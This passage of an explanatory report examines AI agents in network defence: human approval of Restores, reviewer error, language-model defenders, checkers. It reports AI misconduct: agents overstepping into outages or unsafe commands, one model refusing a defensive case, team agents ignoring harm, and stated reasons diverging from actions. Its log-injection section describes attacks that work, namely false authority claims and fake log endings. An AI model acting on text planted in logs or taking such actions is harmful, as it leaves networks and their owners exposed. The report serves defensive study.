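| Slower reviewer | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.20 |
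| Fast-spreading wiper | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Restore that destroys unsaved work | 20 | 1 | 4 | 0.83 |

The last two rows assume that an untreated intrusion would do much more than 10 points of damage. They show why human approval suits irreversible actions but works poorly against fast attacks.

Asking can also be better than doing nothing, which has an expected loss of $10p$. Against the slow intruder who keeps the estimate $p$ at 0.15, the expected loss is 1.5 from doing nothing and 0.9 from asking. But if the review takes 8 minutes, the damage and the Restore add up to a loss of 10, the same as ignoring the intruder. An attacker could cause that delay by putting a single false alert ahead of the real one in the reviewer's queue. The queue could be long even without an attacker, because the 430 mistaken responses a day estimated earlier for C-MADF would take 29 hours to review at 4 minutes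 each.

A team can use a reviewer more efficiently than two separate agents. If both agents estimate 0.4 and one reviewer checks the copies in turn, the average penalty is 2.4 + 4 = 6.4. If agent A restores its copy immediately while the reviewer checks agent B's, the average falls to 2 + 2.4 = 4.4, provided A's copy is back online before B's Restore begins.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Let $m$ be the probability that the reviewer refuses a Restore that is needed, and $f$ the probability that they approve one that is not. With a 4-minute review, asking costs

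$$p\,[6(1-m) + 10m] + 2f(1-p)$$

With $m = 0.2$ and $f = 0.1$, the agent should ask a human only when $p$ is between about 0.06 and 0.27. It should wait if $p$ is lower and restore at once if $p$ is higher.

The reviewer may also be asleep or unreachable. In CAGE 4, Operational Zone A loses all its connections during its mission, so the agent there could not ask anyone outside. If no answer comes, any intruder stays in place under an approval rule, for an average loss of $10p$. Under a veto rule with 4 minutes' notice, the agent restores the copy anyway, for a loss of $2 + 4p$. The approval rule does better at $p = 0.25$, with a loss of 2.5 against 3, but the veto rule does better at $p = 0.5$, with a loss of 4 against 5.

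The agent can often take a reversible step while it waits. Suppose isolating the copy causes users a harm of 0.5 and stops the damage. The average harm is then $0.5 + 2p$, or 1.3 at $p = 0.4$, compared with 2 for restoring at once and 2.4 for asking without isolation. Isolation would not help against a wiper already running on the copy, and isolating both copies would cause the outage that the owner wants to avoid.

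### What official guidance asked for in 2026

Two sets of government guidance cover these choices. The first, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), mainly concerns agents built on language models. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May on behalf of six agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Under it, organisations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require approval where an error would have serious consequences, as with system resets or the deletion of critical records. It recommends agreement among several agents when the stakes are moderate, and a person's approval as well when they are high.

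The guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. A rule based on confidence only partly satisfies this, because the owner sets the limit of one third but the agent supplies the estimate. Two false alerts, each three times as likely on a compromised copy as on a clean one, would raise an estimate from 0.1 to 0.5, above the limit, and the agent would restore without asking. The guidance calls for agents to stop and escalate when uncertain, but an attacker may mislead an agent without making it uncertain.

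The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) with the British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies (NCSC-NZ, 2026). The document limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and requires approval for destructive or irreversible changes, such as system restoration. Under these rules, an agent in CAGE 4 could set up a decoy on its own but would need approval for every Restore, whatever its estimate.

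An owner can also misjudge which actions are reversible. In the Swedish cyber range, Nyberg and colleagues found that the seemingly narrow response of deleting a compromised user account broke the machine when that account was root. The attack tool mostly took over the root account.

The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August covers how to supervise running agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it recommends a named person responsible for the agents, real-time monitoring, logs that feed into incident response, and a way to halt all autonomous activity immediately. The halt may include cutting the agents off from the network and the AI model. Heaton adds that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own account, so that staff can identify and switch off one that misbehaves.

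In CAGE 4, an emergency stop could prevent a defending team's next Restore but not one already under way. Stopping the team also leaves the network without its automated defenders, which an attacker might want. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* advises organisations to test how defence would continue if their AI tools failed. For a learned team, that probably means having a playbook ready and staff who can run it.

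The NCSC's longer-term plans go further than its current advice. Computer Weekly reports that Cyber Shield's agents would not necessarily need human intervention.

### How often people catch a mistake

Approval is useful only if reviewers notice bad requests. Bono (2025) tested this at Microsoft in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, using the company's own product, an agent that judges whether reported emails are malicious. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each classified 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdict and reasons, and a control group worked unaided. A third group received the emails in the agent's order without knowing an agent was involved.

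The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono changed some of its verdicts and attached plausible reasons. The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Unaided analysts |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

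Only the differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the "malicious" verdicts uncritically. But each analyst saw only one wrong verdict of this kind, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. About half of each group called these harmless emails malicious, so neither group was a good check on the agent.

A request to restore a machine resembles a "malicious" verdict on an email. With the trial's error rates, $m = 0.12$ and $f = 0.54$, the formula makes asking worse than the better of waiting and restoring at every value of $p$. At $p = 0.2$, the expected loss is 2.16 for asking and 2 for either alternative. Reviewing a machine is a different task from judging an email, but the result shows that a reviewer who approves half of all unnecessary Restores adds little except delay.

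The "not malicious" verdicts had mixed effects. Bono told the analysts that these verdicts were right 95% of the time. The trial's rates imply that, for every 100 of these verdicts, analysts who saw them would miss 2.3 threats and raise 13 false alarms, while unaided analysts would miss 0.9 threats and raise 33 false alarms. Seeing the verdicts would improve analysts' overall accuracy, but it would leave an owner worse off if one missed threat is worse for them than 14 false alarms. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments test how signals of an AI's reliability affect analysts when some errors are worse than others.

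Microsoft's product closes emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst, so analysts don't see malicious emails that it closes by mistake. Closing emails this way accounted for most of the productivity gain, which was up to 6.5 times as many threats found per minute. Approval rules for agents that defend networks have a similar gap, because an agent that wrongly does nothing sends no request. The owner could have analysts check a random sample of the agent's decisions not to act.

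Other research suggests that over-reliance depends on the reviewer and the work involved. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower for people at the US military academy at West Point than for the general public, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. A SOC would create the same problem if reviewers could approve an action with one click but had to write a justification to refuse it.

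### Whether explanations improve decisions

In Bono's trial, the analysts saw verdicts and reasons together, so the trial doesn't show the effect of each separately. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four kinds of explanation in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged four simulated alerts with each kind.

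| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence display with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The kind of explanation affected decisions as well as trust. Counterfactuals took the most effort, but participants described them as a clear way to test the AI's logic. Novices tended to accept the written reasons uncritically. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that any of the four kinds of explanation was better than none. It measured trust with a questionnaire, which captures how much people trusted the AI but not whether they trusted it when it was right.

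*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 58 people in which working with a language model improved decisions by reducing false positives in phishing detection and missed attacks in intrusion detection. Participants kept some of the benefit when they later worked alone. These improvements came from the whole collaboration, not from explanations alone.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. For a Restore, naming one alert the analyst can verify is therefore likely to be more useful than giving a fluent account of the whole incident. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by AI often omitted critical details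 or contained errors.

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely on AI less blindly if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. If this added a minute to the review in the database example, the limit for asking would fall from 0.33 to 0.29. That small drop seems acceptable if deciding first prevents many wrong approvals.

No analyst in these experiments had to approve a Restore or a firewall change, so an owner has no published error rates for those decisions. The owner could measure them by adding test requests with known answers to the queue, much as Bono did with the altered verdicts, and recording how often reviewers are wrong and how long they take.

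## Language-model agents in the defending team

A language-model agent can write a request in plain English that an analyst can read quickly, which helps when the analyst has four minutes to approve a Restore. It can also accept rules the owner has stated in words. The learned policies in CAGE 4 can do neither, because they only turn a list of at most 210 numbers into a choice of action.

### How the loop works

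Castro, Campbell and colleagues built language-model defenders for CAGE 4 in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*. Each agent repeats the same loop at every step:

1. A program turns the simulator's data into text: the mission phase, the agent's last action and whether it worked, messages from teammates, and any suspicious activity.
2. The program sends this text to the model with a fixed prompt that describes the job, defines the actions and gives sample replies.
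3. The model replies with an action and a reason.
4. The program passes the action to the simulator. If it can't interpret the reply, the agent does nothing on that step.
5. The agent broadcasts eight bits. Five show which agents' zones suspicious activity has come from, two give the level of compromise in its own zone, and one shows whether it is busy.

On a real network, the fourth step is a tool call, in which the model writes a command and ordinary software runs it. More capable agents also write a plan first and revise it as results come in.

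An owner can use the model on an unfamiliar network and change its behaviour by editing a sentence in the prompt, without retraining it. But the prompt can mislead the model about what an action does, whereas a learned policy discovers an action's effects by trying it. When the prompt didn't define Remove, the model took it to mean disconnecting the machine. The final prompt warned that Restore interrupts users, which may be why the agent never used Restore.

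### An early result in CAGE 4

Castro and colleagues tested one language-model agent alongside four of the simulator's default defenders to choose a prompt. With GPT-4o-mini and plain instructions, this team scored −2,888. That score is weak evidence of how a team made up entirely of language models performs, which they tested separately. Across several types of attacker, a team of five GPT-4o-mini agents averaged −2,547 and a team of five KEEP agents averaged −493. Against an attacker that concentrates on Impact, the language models did worse than no defence.

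These are early results from small models, with only two episodes per test. The setup also limited the models because each request contained only the current observation, without the record of earlier alerts that the contest's winners had found very useful.

The language-model team took about 104 times as long as the KEEP team, at roughly one second per decision. This delay is a serious problem when running thousands of simulated episodes but matters much less on a real network, where rebuilding a machine takes minutes.

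Castro and colleagues also tested a mixed team, with a language model guarding headquarters and KEEP agents guarding the other four zones. The best model, o3-mini, was also the slowest. It mostly set up decoys and analysed machines, and it used Remove or blocked traffic when teammates reported a compromise. About a fifth of its stated reasons concerned earlier actions that seemed to have failed. The prompt gave it no option to wait, so it may have been investigating actions that were still running.

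### Larger models on larger networks

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested whether a model could defend networks of different sizes without training on them. The defender has two levels. A planner picks a subnet to defend for five steps, and an executor decides at each step whether to set up a decoy there, isolate a machine or do nothing. Either level can be a learned policy or a language model. The table gives results for the largest network in the CyberWheel simulator, a network of 1,010 machines.

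| Planner | Executor | Steps on which the attacker spread | Steps with Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 17.95% | 15.20% |
| Qwen3-32B | Learned | 11.75% | 9.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Learned | 11.75% | 9.25% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 1.15% | 0.10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00% | 0.00% |
| Trendyol 70B, trained for security | Trendyol 70B | 14.45% | 11.60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 17.00% | 14.10% |

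Llama 3.3 70B did about as well on networks of 100 machines as on networks of 15. The learned defender did worse as networks grew, even though the researchers retrained it for each size. Security training did not guarantee success, as the Trendyol model shows.

A language model helped much less when it only planned. Three different planners, including Qwen3-8B, gave identical results on the large network, so either all three chose the same subnets or the learned executor acted much the same whatever the plan was. Doppalapudi and colleagues did not test the opposite arrangement, a learned planner with a language-model executor.

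The published measures also leave out disruption. The simulator's reward deducts 10 points for isolating a healthy machine, but the results don't include rewards or the number of machines isolated. A defender that cut off half the company could also bring the attacker's success close to zero. The attacker followed a script, and all the tests used one random seed.

### Defending live machines

*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a short note from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists three defensive uses for AI: strengthening systems, investigating threats and automating the response. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested agents that do all three on virtual machines. Claude Opus 4.6 controlled both attack and defence in their tests, whereas Masukawa and colleagues had used a language model only to attack.

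On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 targets when there was no defence and none when a defending agent ran on every machine. A single agent with full access to all the machines did equally well and cost $1.31 instead of $63. Both defences were scored as complete successes, but they worked by rejecting connections so broadly that every server became unreachable, which a company would consider an outage.

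The researchers then used two smaller but more realistic ranges and gave the defenders administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. On the first, the defenders changed all the domain passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found the commands that had set the new passwords, and took over the domain. The defence still tripled the attack time to about 12 hours and reduced the number of compromised machines from 11 to 6.

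On the second range, the defenders detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it 16 minutes later, before it compromised anything. The network's strong passwords may have helped. A smaller model, alias2-mini, also lost no machines there, although it had put firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls. On the first range, the same model locked itself out by disabling password login before installing a key. Each of these results comes from a single run, and some of the researchers work for the company that provides the ranges.

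*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models copies of disks from ten compromised machines, along with security alerts, and asked them to investigate and propose repairs. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions had raised alerts.

| Model | Detection score | Repair plan score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
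| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

No model found and fixed everything on any machine. The models usually dealt with what the alerts showed but missed changes that had raised no alert. Their plans often stopped at the first obvious fix, such as deleting a malicious file without replacing stolen passwords. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one case involving a self-spreading program, and its average excludes that case. An owner would need a fallback in case the defender declines to help during an incident.

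Language models can now do useful defensive work on real systems, but not reliably enough to work unsupervised. These tests do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the Zero Energy range. It may well defend better than the models tested, but its success as an attacker does not show that it would keep services running.

### Why a readable reason may be wrong

A language model produces both its action and its stated reason by predicting likely text, so the reason need not describe what determined the action. If the reply gives the action first, the model writes the reason after the choice is fixed. If the reason comes first, it can influence the choice, but so can parts of the input that the model leaves out of the reason.

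In the CAGE 4 tests, the o3-mini agent sometimes attributed one teammate's message to another or changed the definition of an action. A mistaken reason can still be faithful. If the agent blocked traffic because it confused agents 3 and 4, a reason that contains the same confusion shows the analyst what went wrong. The reason would be unfaithful if the agent would have blocked the traffic even without any message.

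In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) found a clearer gap between what a model said and what it did. Shah hid commands in cloud logs and asked models to investigate the problems recorded there. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed its most obviously malicious part, but then ran the rest, which changed a live system's settings. An analyst who read only the warning would have thought the system was safe.

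In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the attack in 115 of 160 trials and ran dangerous commands of its own in 31, though never the planted ones. The two sets of trials may not overlap, so the totals don't show that the model recognised an attack and then acted unsafely.

The removal test for input scores also works for written reasons. If a database agent writes that it restored copy A because of an alert about a suspicious process, an engineer can delete the alert and run the model many times. If the agent restores copy A just as often without the alert, the alert did not determine the decision.

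### Instructions hidden in logs

Security logs contain text that attackers choose. The log entry for a failed login includes the username the intruder typed, and a web server's log includes the address they requested. When a language model reads the log, this text enters the same prompt as the owner's instructions. An intruder could use a username or file name that reads like a note from the security team saying the activity is an approved test. A learned policy that receives only a yes-or-no entry for a failed login cannot be misled in this way, though false alerts can still mislead it.

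In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured the risk with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. They added four kinds of hidden text to records of attacks and asked the model to classify the records, summarise them or recommend a response. The hidden text succeeded if the model classified the record as harmless, left out or played down the intrusion, or recommended doing nothing.

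Commands to ignore previous instructions never changed a classification. The two most effective kinds were false claims of authority and text that imitated the end of a log followed by a verdict. The last column averages the published results for only those two kinds.

| Safeguard | Success, all four kinds | Success, two most effective kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Mark log fields as untrusted data | 17.3% | 33.2% |
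| Mark fields and delete suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| Mark fields and allow only fixed replies | 11.8% | 23.5% |

The last column is the better guide, because attackers will choose the attacks that work. Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of a log succeeded in 96% of summaries without safeguards and in 38% with fixed replies. Such attacks also undermine human approval, since a reviewer may rely on a summary to decide whether to act.

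Shah tested eight models that could run commands. When the prompt told them to investigate and fix problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, GPT-4o did so in 52.5% of trials, and Llama 3.3 70B in 86.2%. Llama 3.3 70B was also the best defender in CyberWheel, but observations there contain no text written by the attacker, so this result does not show that it would be safe with real logs.

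Telling the models not to carry out fixes reduced the rate to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B and below 2% for the rest, but an autonomous defender has to carry out fixes. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same commands outside a log. In a team, an agent that copied a log entry into a warning would also pass any instruction hidden in it to its teammates under its own name.

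### When every agent leaves the problem to another

A team can also fail without being attacked. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of language models may behave less ethically than a single agent built on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used software and consulting tasks to investigate why.

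In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs below a limit, but it was impossible to do both. Either one agent worked alone, or a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but about 1 point with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

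Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it, excused it or left it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across models, a single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

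Neither making each programmer responsible for safety nor having agents review one another's work closed the gap on the sepsis task. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, usually helped. The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a safety document written by the manager.

All the models were versions of Claude, and none of the tasks involved network defence, but the division of labour is similar. An agent that guards one zone might notice that its firewall change has cut off a service elsewhere and leave the problem to the agent there. A safety lead could check services across the whole network and reverse harmful actions. But it would need access to every zone, which would make it a valuable target for attackers, and it could not help a zone whose links were down.

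### Combining a language model, a learned policy and a checker

One way to avoid hidden instructions is to use the language model only during training. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a model analyses moments when an intruder is spreading through a simulated network and suggests which machines matter most. The defender then receives extra reward in training for acting on those machines. The developers discard the language model afterwards, so attackers cannot reach it through the logs and it adds no delay. But without it, the team cannot write readable messages or follow new instructions.

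In *Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2026), a language model plans for the whole network and learned agents act locally. This division keeps the many small decisions fast, but the CyberWheel results suggest that better planning achieves little if the learned agents act badly. A language model could instead explain a learned policy's actions. Its explanation would be a guess about another program, so an engineer would need to base it on measurements of which inputs changed the decision.

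A separate checker can enforce the owner's rules, whichever part of the system chooses the action. Ordinary software can easily catch some of the errors that language models make. *ARENA* (2026) mentions invented IP addresses, actions on machines outside the agent's authority, and isolating a production server before collecting evidence. *SOCpilot* (2026) checks proposed incident responses with a fixed rule engine. Its developers rejected putting the rules only in the prompt, because this leaves no repeatable audit trail and a model update can change the behaviour. They also rejected using a second language model as judge, because it might give different verdicts on the same action.

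*Soteria* (2026) checks a whole plan before the first step runs, proving that each tool call meets its conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck and that no possible run breaks a rule. This suits rules about order, such as collecting evidence before isolating a server. *CyberLLM* (2026), a system for vehicle security, also checks that the information behind an action came from an authenticated source. Authentication alone would not stop hidden instructions, because a genuine log server can deliver a username in which an attacker has written them.

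Someone also has to turn written rules into code. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts rules from policy documents and checks the actions of web-browsing agents against them. It identified 90.1% of violated rules and raised false alarms in 4.8% of cases. A checker that misses about one violation in ten is useful for monitoring, but it cannot guarantee that both database copies will never go offline.

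*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates written rules into formal ones, which a fixed program then enforces. *ActGov* (2026) has a language model draft the rules, a solver search them for gaps and conflicts, and an administrator review them. The review is still necessary because a solver can prove that two rules conflict but cannot determine whether the owner meant "offline" to include an isolated machine.

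These studies test the parts separately, but the database example shows how they might work together. Suppose hidden text leads the language model to try to restore both copies. The checker allows one Restore and blocks the other, so if both copies are clean, the team loses 2 points instead of 24. If the text instead leads the model to treat a real intrusion as harmless, the model does nothing. That breaks no rule about forbidden actions, so the checker doesn't intervene and the intruder stays.

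Pandey and Bhujang recommend letting a model advise inaction only if a program can check the supporting evidence. An owner could go further and also send every alert, with the attacker's text removed, to the learned policy. The language model could then request more investigation or propose another response, but text in a log could not lead it to cancel the policy's response.
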